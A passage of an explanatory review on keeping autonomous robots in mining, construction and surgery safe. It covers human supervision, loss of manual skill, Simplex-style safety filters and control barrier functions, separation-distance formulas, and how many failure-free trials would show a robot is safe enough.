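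Better displays may help supervisors, but a display that people like may not help them react. Nunoo (2025) had 20 people supervise a simulated autonomous crop sprayer through two interfaces, one with graphical indicators and live video and one with indicators alone. Participants rated the video version significantly more usable. Nunoo also measured how accurately and quickly they detected faults, which matters more for safety than the usability ratings.

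Too many alarms can be as bad as too little information. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, operators supervising underground loaders had to acknowledge every fault message, and at least one had become too used to the messages to react to a critical error. Engineers then reduced the number of messages shown.

Northparkes also provides some practical evidence of how many machines one person can manage. Operators there steer each loader's bucket remotely while it fills, and the loader then drives to the dump and back by itself. One person could run four loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. An Australian operation with semi-autonomous dozers trained its operators on two machines and worked up to four. The operator on the Puerto Rico runway that Raczon described managed three rollers. Rollers are slow and repeat simple passes, so three may be easy to manage, but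 the number alone doesn't show how quickly the operator could respond to a problem.

The more machines one supervisor covers, the more likely a machine is to need help while the supervisor is busy with another. Suppose each machine works for 30 minutes on average before it needs help, and help takes three minutes on average, with both times varying at random. With three machines, about 18% of calls for help would come while the supervisor was busy. With six, about 44% would. The three minutes must include the time the supervisor needs to work out what is going on. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used both that time and the time spent intervening to assess whether one operator could handle several vehicles.

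If a roller stops safely and waits, the contractor loses a few minutes of work when the supervisor is busy. But an 18% chance that the supervisor is busy is far too high if the roller needs that person's help to avoid hitting someone. So the number of machines one person can safely supervise depends at least as much on how reliably the machines reach a safe state as on the person's skill.

### Surgeons as supervisors

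A surgeon supervising a robot normally has one patient and stands close by, which should make it easier to notice trouble. All the participants in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions.

Published data on how quickly surgeons take over from an autonomous robot are hard to find. The studies listed in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants, mostly report workload, completion time or users' confidence. One typical study of ten participants found that automatic camera control reduced their workload. Confidence is weak evidence that a surgeon could take over, given how many drivers wrongly believed they had taken over.

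Lower workload could help a surgeon notice problems, provided they turn the freed attention to the patient. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robot that sucks blood away while the surgeon steers the other instruments. Users finished a surgical task faster and found it less mentally demanding than when they controlled the suction themselves. The system estimated the user's workload from brain signals and eye movements, and started suction when workload was high. Its estimates were 80% accurate, which may be good enough for timing suction but would be a poor basis for deciding whether a surgeon was ready to take control.

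The right amount of supervision seems to depend on the task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) describes two experiments in which a simple horizontal cut went best with little supervision of the robot. More complex tasks went better, but took longer, when the person was more involved. This suggests that a surgeon should be closely involved before the difficult part of an operation begins, instead of waiting for the robot to ask for help.

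Researchers have also studied what to do about a surgeon whose attention wanders. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024), participants used a robot to drill a 30-millimetre hole in artificial bone. Partway through, they solved arithmetic problems on another screen for 20 seconds. Each participant drilled once under full robot control, once under full human control, and once with control shared according to their visual attention. The experiment realistically treats distraction as normal. Even at one millimetre per second, a drill would advance 20 millimetres in that time.

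Earlier warnings would give surgeons more time to respond. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) tested software that checks a robot's movements against safety limits specific to each step and warns the surgeon before an error does harm. The results were encouraging but preliminary because they came from a few trials in which nonexperts performed a single task on a laboratory bench.

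### Losing the skill to take over

A person who rarely does a job by hand may do it badly when the machine hands it back. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* quotes Sharon Parker, who studies the effects of technology on work, as saying that heavy automation had led some pilots to "forget how to fly". She expects the same problem in many other occupations.

The best-known medical evidence concerns finding growths in the bowel, not operating a robot. In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the software in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each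 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives the results.

| Unaided colonoscopies | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found a cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

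The share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The other differences could be due to chance, and doctors found advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, as often as before. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

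Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, raises several objections. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The later patients may not all have been assigned at random to an examination without the software. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how many growths they find and could have changed during the study. There were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. Detection was low throughout, at 25.7% overall compared with an American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who normally find more.

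The fall in detection is harder to dismiss because the later group contained more men, who were more likely to have an adenoma found. That difference alone should have raised detection. After the researchers adjusted for sex, age and other factors, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower. This is reasonable evidence that something got worse, but not that the doctors had lost a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit that might be easier to reverse. An earlier study that Zhou cites found that doctors moved their eyes less when using this kind of software.

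The finding also has to be weighed against the software's benefit. Across 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without. A hospital that always has working software might therefore find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors became somewhat worse at finding them without it.

When a surgical robot stops, the surgeon must be able to finish the operation by hand, often at its most difficult moment. Surgical teams needed that skill in most of the system errors reported to the FDA. Congdon's *AI in the OR* reports the opinion of Ehsan Jazini, a spinal surgeon, that training programmes are concerned about how to keep teaching basic techniques as more technology becomes available. No comparable before-and-after study of surgeons' manual skill seems to exist.

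Other industries preserve skills by making people practise. Airlines require pilots to fly manually some of the time and to train in simulators. At an automated underground coal mine, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that miners rotated between the surface control room and the coal face, which kept up their knowledge of both. They also point out that losing manual skill matters only if the plan for running the machine includes returning to manual control. A mine can sometimes leave a truck parked until a specialist arrives, but a hospital has to keep somebody in the room who can finish the operation. That person needs regular practice on real patients or a very good substitute. If robots eventually get better results than surgeons, patients whose operations are done by hand for practice can expect worse results than a robot would have given them.

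## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits while it works?

Engineers usually keep a learned policy within limits by placing a simpler program, a safety filter, between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each movement the policy proposes against stated limits, then passes it on, changes it or replaces it with a fallback such as braking. Because the filter is a short program, engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than a network with millions of parameters. The filter also responds within milliseconds, while a human supervisor needs seconds.

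### An idea from factory upgrades

This design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for a problem unrelated to machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the output that most of them produced. This doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. Similarly, policies trained on the same demonstrations tend to share mistakes.

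Simplex runs two different controllers instead of several copies of one. The new, complex controller normally operates the machine, and a simpler, trusted one takes over if the machine leaves its normal operating states. Sha and colleagues call states that involve damage or injury "mishap" states, and those between normal operation and a mishap "hazardous". The trusted controller must take over before the machine gets too close to a mishap. They demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audiences were invited to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and Sha and colleagues report that the bugs could not degrade the control.

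In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the design to neural networks controlling a pendulum and a small rover. The network ran under an ordinary operating system, while the safety monitor, backup controller and motor connections were in an isolated part of the same computer. The backup could therefore take over if the network gave a bad command, responded too late or came under attack. For the rover, the monitor enforced limits on speed and on distance from obstacles.

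The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. Software then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

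Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter doesn't get harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when they change that controller. This is a large advantage for learned policies, because developers retrain them often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends Simplex, because testing and verification before use cannot anticipate everything a learning system will meet. But Hobbs and colleagues intend the filter to add to confidence in the main controller, not to substitute for that confidence.

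The design also needs a fallback that works. A truck can usually brake, but in surgery the trusted fallback is often a person, who needs time to take over.

Engineers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "latched" systems, which stay with the backup until a stated release condition is met, from "unlatched" ones, which return control as soon as the machine is back in a safe state. The two Australian trucks that drove off as workers were about to board behaved much like an unlatched system. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching frequently between two controllers can make a machine unstable.

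### Why the filter has to act early

A machine can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no command can prevent the crash. They therefore count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

For a vehicle heading straight for an obstacle at distance *d*, with speed *v* and braking deceleration *b*, the condition is

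*d* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0

The truck in the earlier takeover example needed 14 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road and 28 on a wet one. On a wet road, a filter programmed with the dry figure would classify a truck 20 metres from an obstacle as safe even though a collision was already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues point out more generally that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

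### Deriving a limit on each command

A control barrier function turns this idea into a limit on every command. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the version described here. Let *h*(*x*) measure how far the machine's state *x* is from danger, so that *x* is safe when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For an instrument near a forbidden zone, *h* can simply be the distance from the instrument's tip to the edge of the zone. Every command must then satisfy

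d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. To see why this keeps the tip out of the zone, move α*h* to the left and multiply both sides by *e*<sup>α*t*</sup>, which is always positive:

*e*<sup>α*t*</sup>(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*) ≥ 0

The left side is the rate of change of *h* · *e*<sup>α*t*</sup>. Since that rate is never negative, *h* · *e*<sup>α*t*</sup> never falls below its starting value, *h*(0), which gives

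*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)*e*<sup>−α*t*</sup>

The right side shrinks towards zero but never drops below it, so a tip that starts outside the zone stays outside.

Suppose the tip is 5 mm from the zone and α is 2 per second. Then d*h*/d*t* must be at least −10 mm per second, so the tip may approach at no more than 10 mm per second. At 1 mm from the zone, the limit is 2 mm per second, and at the edge it is zero. The tip may retreat at any speed. Some earlier methods required d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 everywhere, which would have stopped the instrument from approaching the zone from any distance.

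The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the policy's, which is the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖² while satisfying the condition on d*h*/d*t*. If the policy commands 30 mm per second towards the zone and 20 mm per second sideways, the filter reduces the 30 to 10 and leaves the 20 unchanged. Far from the zone, it changes nothing. For many robots, d*h*/d*t* depends linearly on the command, so the selection is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

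The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real filter acts at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.2 seconds and holds each command until the next check. With α at 2, a tip 5 mm from the zone moves at most 2 mm between checks. With α at 10, the speed limit would be 50 mm per second, and the tip could travel 10 mm, ending 5 mm into the zone, before the filter acted again.

Sometimes no command satisfies all the limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the safety condition conflicts with what the motors can deliver. For example, an organ might move towards an instrument faster than the arm can withdraw. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, so engineers must decide in advance what the robot will do in such cases.

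A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the policy steers the tip straight at a round zone with its goal on the far side, the filter removes the forward movement, and with no sideways movement left, the tip stops near the edge. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can create these unwanted resting points even when the original controller would always have reached its goal. Some of them are stable, so the robot returns to them after a small push.

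### A filter for learned surgical policies

To use a barrier function, the filter needs a model of the robot to predict how each command will change *h*. In March 2026, *SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy), by Hu, Guan and colleagues, proposed learning this model from data. They trained a small neural network on 100 demonstrations per task to predict how a surgical instrument's position and orientation change in response to a command.

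The filter applies two kinds of constraint. A spatial constraint keeps the instrument tip out of a sphere or cylinder that represents a vessel or other delicate structure. A behavioural constraint keeps the robot close to states that appeared in the demonstrations, because the learned model is less reliable elsewhere.

The team also allowed for errors in the model. They measured the largest difference between the predicted and actual rates of movement, *E*, and tightened the condition by that amount. The tip's predicted approach speed can then be no more than α*h* − *E*, where *h* is the distance to the zone. If *E* were 3 mm per second, the limit in the example above would fall from 10 to 7 mm per second. The full method also allows for errors in the predicted position.

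Hu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on several kinds of policy, with 60 runs in each setting. The table shows their results for cylindrical zones with a reinforcement-learning policy and a diffusion policy, which learns by imitation.

| Task | Policy | Entered the zone, no filter | Entered the zone, with filter | Finished without entering, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 0% | 100% |
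| Reach a needle | Diffusion | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Retrieve gauze | Reinforcement learning | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze | Diffusion | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Pick up a needle | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up a needle | Diffusion | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Move a block between pegs | Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0% | 65% |
| Move a block between pegs | Diffusion | 100% | 10% | 65% |

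With the filter, the reinforcement-learning policy never entered a zone, including in four further settings with spheres. The diffusion policy still entered in seven of the eight settings, though much less often than before. The filter also stopped it from finishing many tasks. When picking up a needle near a cylinder, it stayed out of the zone but didn't finish in about 83% of runs. Without the filter, and ignoring the zone, it had finished 99% of the time. These runs may have stalled at the unwanted resting points described above, though Hu and colleagues don't give a cause.

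On a real da Vinci research robot, the reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone in every trial without the filter and in none with it. The comparison covered only ten trials, too few to rule out occasional failures. In another test, the filter steered a cutting movement on an artificial lung around a spherical zone, but that movement followed a path planned in advance rather than a learned policy.

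Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe as long as the model's error never exceeds *E*. They took *E* from the largest error they had observed, but a larger one could occur later. The behavioural constraint is meant to prevent that by keeping the robot in familiar states. But the filter enforces this constraint using the same learned model, so the argument is partly circular.

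The diffusion policy's entries into the zones show that at least one of the proof's assumptions failed even in simulation. Model error may be part of the reason, since the model's largest error for the diffusion policy rose in all eight settings when the filter was on, by a factor of 1.4 to 11. Presumably the detours around the zones took the instrument into states that the demonstrations covered poorly, which would make the model least accurate when the filter most depends on it.

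The spatial constraint applies only to the tip of the instrument, so the shaft could still press on a vessel. The zones are also fixed shapes defined in advance, whereas real organs move. Hu and colleagues leave detecting the zones from camera images to future work.

### Simpler guards

Many useful guards need no barrier function, and Yee and colleagues used several in their rabbit experiments. The controller limited the instruments to 50 mm per second, although the surgeon's own movements had reached about 110, so the team ran the policy at five steps a second instead of the ten used in the demonstrations. The 5 mm limit on how far a shaft could stray from its entry point also indirectly guarded against pushing too hard.

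An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold. In the rabbit study, electrosurgery required a strong enough request, a repeat of that request, closed jaws, an armed system and a lock released by an operator. Requiring two requests filters out a single stray output but delays the action by about a fifth of a second. If stray requests were independent and occurred at 1% of steps, two in a row would occur at only one step in 10,000. But errors tend to cluster in similar images, so the real benefit is probably much smaller. The policy can also meet the first three conditions by itself, since it makes the requests and closes the jaws. The operator's lock therefore gives the strongest protection, provided the operator is watching the tissue and doesn't release the lock out of habit.

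Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues also set limits on the policy's errors in requesting current, measured on recordings kept out of its training. They allowed up to 5% false requests and 30% missed ones. The higher limit for missed requests makes sense because a miss usually just delays the cut. The policy's actual rates were 1.9% and 3.2%.

Force limits work best where the job needs little force. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) describes factory robots that slow down near people so that any contact stays below the force and pressure limits for the part of the body at risk. Such a limit can't be relied on to protect bystanders from an excavator, because digging takes more than enough force to crush someone. In surgery, a force limit can reduce the risk that the robot pulls too hard and tears tissue, but a sharp blade can open an artery with very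 little force.

A geofence is a no-go zone for a vehicle, marked on a digital map. The vehicle compares its estimated position with the boundary and stops before crossing it. The boundary needs a margin for positioning error as well as for braking. A truck that needs 14 metres to stop, and whose position estimate may be off by one metre, has to start braking at least 15 metres from the boundary. For an excavator, the software must also monitor the arm, because the bucket can swing across a boundary while the tracks stay still. A geofence also depends on an accurate map. At one Australian mine, trucks reversed over new banks of earth that nobody had added to the map.

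### Keeping a machine away from a walking person

People move, so a fixed boundary does not protect them. Standards for industrial robots instead calculate how far away a person must be for the robot to stop in time. Bricher and Müller give the formula as

*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

*S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves before the robot stops, *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is its braking distance. *C* allows for a person reaching into the area before the sensors detect them. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system can't measure a person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2 metres per second within half a metre of the robot.

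ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes the separation distance in its mandatory requirements for industrial robots. The standard doesn't apply to medical robots or cranes, and doesn't cover the hazards of robots that travel on mobile platforms or work underground. Applying the formula to a loader on a building site therefore relies on analogy, though the physics is the same.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites the formula in terms of speeds and times. If the machine travels at *v*<sub>r</sub> and the person at *v*<sub>h</sub>, directly towards each other, then

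*S*<sub>p</sub> = (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *v*<sub>h</sub>)*t*<sub>react</sub> + (*v*<sub>r</sub>/2 + *v*<sub>h</sub>)*t*<sub>stop</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

where *t*<sub>react</sub> is the time for sensing and computing, and *t*<sub>stop</sub> is the time for braking. The machine's speed is halved in the second term because that is its average speed while it brakes steadily to a stop.

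For example, a driverless loader might take half a second to react, then slow by 2 metres per second every second on dry ground and by 1 metre per second every second on wet ground. This example assumes that the last three terms add up to one metre.

| | 3 m/s, dry | 3 m/s, wet | 6 m/s, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 3.2 m | 5.6 m | 5.6 m |
| Loader travels before braking | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
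| Loader travels while braking | 2.3 m | 4.5 m | 9.0 m |
| Reach and position errors | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Separation needed | 8.0 m | 12.6 m | 18.6 m |

At 3 metres per second on dry ground, the loader travels less than 4 metres before it stops, but it has to start reacting when the person is 8 metres away. Much of the difference comes from the person walking towards it. Doubling the loader's speed more than doubles the required separation, which is a problem on sites where crews work close to machines.

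Slow detection also increases the safety distance required. At 3 metres per second, each extra half-second of reaction time adds 2.3 metres. Bricher and Müller found that the longest delays occurred when the event came just after the camera took an image, because the computer then had to do most of the processing twice. Engineers have to use that worst-case delay because a person can step out at any moment.

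The formula also assumes that the system detects the person. Conventional laser scanners react to any object, which makes them dependable but causes many unnecessary slowdowns. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to recognise people and individual body parts, so that the robot could move faster when only a less vulnerable part was near. This cut the time for a factory task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but they state that theirs is not a certified safety system. A filter that depends on such a network is no longer simple. The rule "stop if a person is within 8 metres" may be easy to verify, but the software that recognises people has the same weaknesses as the policy the filter is supposed to check.

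### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of guard detects readings unlike those in the training data. A typical detector gives each new input a score, such as its distance from the nearest training example, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues' behavioural constraint uses such a distance to limit where the robot may go. Nesti and colleagues suggest adding this kind of detector to the Simplex monitor but haven't tested one.

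Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces needless stops but lets more hazards through. Suppose an excavator makes 1,000 digging cycles a day, two of which involve a dangerous and unfamiliar situation. A detector that catches 96% of dangerous cycles and raises a false alarm in 2.5% of the others would have about 25 false alarms a day and two real ones, so only about one alarm in 14 would be genuine. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.25% but caught only 70% of dangerous cycles, the machine would stop needlessly two or three times a day but miss a dangerous situation roughly every other day.

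Engineers might accept 25 short stops a day to avoid that, if operators keep taking the alarms seriously. At least one operator at the Northparkes mine had become so used to frequent messages that a critical error prompted no reaction. Hobbs and colleagues say the questions designers must settle include needless activations and whether operators can turn the system off.

The rabbit study gives a small example of the same choice. In two of its three successful operations, only four of the six starting measurements were within the range of the demonstrations, so a strict rule requiring all six would have prevented both. This shows that unfamiliar conditions aren't necessarily dangerous, although three operations are too few to show that the strict rule would be a mistake.

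Familiar conditions aren't necessarily safe either. The robot that pulled books from a shelf did badly in front of a white background that was common in its training data. A detector that flags unfamiliar input would probably have accepted those images.

The response to an alarm should also depend on the job. An excavator can stop and wait for a remote supervisor. A surgical robot could endanger the patient if it stopped whenever smoke made the image look unusual, so slowing down or asking the surgeon to confirm the next step may be better. It might stop completely only when its instruments are clear of tissue.

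### Dangers that pass every check

A filter checks movements against the information it has, so it cannot correct a mistake in that information. Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the smaller tube it is supposed to cut. If the same software places the no-go zones, it will protect the wrong tube. The scissors can then approach the main duct slowly, with little force, and cut it without breaking any limit. All five conditions for electrosurgery could also be met with the wrong tissue between the jaws. This kind of mistake is plausible, because in some simulated runs of the SRT-H gallbladder policy the robot grabbed and cut the wrong tube.

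Hazards that the sensors miss have the same effect. An excavator's filter can't keep the bucket away from a buried gas pipe that isn't on any map. The separation calculation also leaves out a person behind a heap of earth until a sensor has a clear view of them. A more sophisticated filter would not solve either problem if it used the same sensors.

Protection has to come from information obtained independently of the policy and the filter. A contractor can check utility records and dig by hand where a pipe may run. A surgeon can identify the duct before allowing the robot to cut it, ideally from the unmarked camera image. A surgeon who sees only an image that the software has already labelled may accept the software's mistake.

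## How much evidence would show that the machine is safe enough?

Safety filters and human checks remove some dangers, but anyone approving a machine also needs to know how often the whole system still fails. Most published trials of learning robots are too small to show this. SRT-H completed its task on all eight gallbladders in its trial, and the policy for removing rabbits' appendixes succeeded in three animals out of four. Both results are compatible with a wide range of true success rates.

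### What eight out of eight means

If a robot succeeds with probability *p* at each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p*<sup>8</sup>. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which so good a result would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p*<sup>8</sup> = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 0.63

The robot's true success rate could therefore be as low as 63%. With three successes in four, both ends of the interval need a calculation. At the lower end, three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, three or fewer would:

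4*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>4</sup> = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.19

1 − *p*<sup>4</sup> = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.99

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify learned policies because, unlike the usual approximations, it is valid for any number of trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, even 20 successes in 20 trials only put the success rate above 83.2%.

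The same survey warns that robot trials may not be independent, because they often share a setup or an operator. Yee and colleagues operated on all four rabbits in one day with the same equipment, so the range of 19% to 99% may be too narrow.

Small trials are also poor at ranking policies. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two policies had 20 trials each and their success rates differed by 18 percentage points, but there was still a more than one in ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was the better one. Scoring partial progress can help, and in one case it cut the number of trials needed to establish a difference from 80 to 18. But these scores are of little use for estimating how often a surgical robot will cut the wrong tube.

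### Counting operations without a failure

If a robot fails at a rate *q*, the chance of *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 operations, *n* must be so large that a robot failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

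The robot therefore needs 2,995 operations without a failure. (The whole 5% goes on one side because only the upper limit on the failure rate matters.) A useful approximation is *n* ≈ 3/*q*.

In gallbladder surgery, the most feared technical error is an injury to the main bile duct. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) studied American hospital patients aged 66 and over whose gallbladders were removed between 2010 and 2021. After conventional keyhole surgery, 0.23% had a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair within a year. To show a lower rate, a robot would need 1,301 operations in a row without such an injury, and researchers would have to follow every patient for a year.

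Requiring a perfect record would also reject many good robots. A robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would have only a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Allowing one injury would reject fewer good robots but would raise the number of operations to about 2,060. A randomised trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot halved the injury rate. The REAL trial of rectal surgery, a large one by surgical standards, had 1,240 patients in total.

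*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an American society of surgeons, says that AI tools that help surgeons identify the anatomy during gallbladder removal should reduce bile duct injuries at several sites. That is the right outcome to measure, but the arithmetic shows that measuring it would be expensive. For autonomous systems, the paper's proposed framework requires trials with a minimum number of procedures, but gives that number only as "X".

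The mix of patients matters as much as their number. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) found that an acutely inflamed gallbladder raised the odds of injury by 74%. In one study it reviewed, unusual bile duct anatomy raised the odds about 17-fold, though the uncertainty interval ran from 3 to 84. Three thousand injury-free operations on patients with ordinary anatomy would therefore provide little evidence of how safely the robot would operate on patients with unusual anatomy.

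### Earlier evidence and software updates

Assessors usually know something about a robot before they test it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with the confidence an assessor already had and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure, from earlier evidence, that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 operations. The method assigns the remaining 20% to a failure rate just above one in 1,000, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean test run by luck. The assessor would then need about 1,730 clean operations, instead of 2,995, to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand would need about 830. These lower numbers are justified only if the earlier evidence supports the initial 80% or 90% confidence.

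A software update can reset the count of failure-free operations, because those operations tested the old version and retraining can damage skills the developers did not mean to change. Suppose a fleet of robots does 500 operations a month and gets a new policy every month. Even with no failures, each version's record would support only the claim that it fails in less than 0.6% of operations, however many years the fleet had been working.

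Restarting from zero after an update is sometimes too strict, for example when the update changes only the colours on a display. For a retrained policy, developers can replay recorded images through both versions and examine every difference in the output. But a replay cannot show what would have happened next if the robot had moved differently.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to statistical methods that reuse evidence from before an update by assuming that the new version is an improvement. That assumption also needs evidence. Their main finding is that a log that doesn't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless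 interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were dangerous.

### Combining different kinds of tests

Nobody could responsibly begin with 3,000 patients, so developers start with tests that endanger no one and move towards real use.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in huge numbers of varied runs, including dangerous ones | The effect of anything the simulator leaves out |
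| Bench or closed-site tests | Problems with real motors, cameras and delays | How the machine copes with bleeding, or with a crew going about its work |
| Live animals | Effects of bleeding, breathing and healing | Results in human anatomy and disease |
| Supervised use | Problems with real patients and sites | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Monitoring after release | Rare failures and gradual decline | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

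Developers can't simply add together results from different kinds of tests. In Sun and colleagues' surgical simulator, an instrument picks up an object when it meets set conditions for position and movement, because the physics software handles soft materials badly. A million successful runs in that simulator would not show how often real gauze slips from the grip. Testing the same situations in simulation and in reality helps developers estimate how far to trust the simulator. Real trials are expensive, which is why *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to get a narrow confidence interval from a limited number of them.

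Supervised use is hard to interpret for a different reason. If a surgeon takes over and the patient does well, the outcome doesn't show whether the robot was about to cause an injury. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with cars, where a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Engineers can reconstruct the drive in a simulator, but the result depends on the model. Reconstructing a half-finished operation would be much harder, because the simulator would also have to predict how the tissue would have responded.

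In surgery, the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term monitoring) sets out an order for these studies. Marcus, Ramirez, Khan and colleagues (2024) adapted it to robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics*. Stage 0 covers everything before the first patient, and Guzman and colleagues report that developers should begin by testing the AI separately from the robot. The IDEAL Collaboration wants every study that could prevent a predictable harm to the first patient to be finished by the end of this stage. All the learned policies for cutting tissue described earlier are still at Stage 0.

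Stage 1 is the first use in people. A few surgeons then refine the procedure in Stage 2a. In Stage 2b, several hospitals follow larger groups of patients and agree on what a trial should measure. Stage 3 compares the robot with the alternative, usually in a randomised trial, and Stage 4 monitors it in routine use.

Under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting Stages 1 and 2a, researchers should state which version of the software they used, what they changed during the study, which errors occurred and how often users disagreed with the AI. These details would help a reader decide whether an update had reset the count. But the guideline is meant for software that advises clinicians, so researchers studying a robot that cuts by itself would also have to report when the surgeon took over or stopped a movement.

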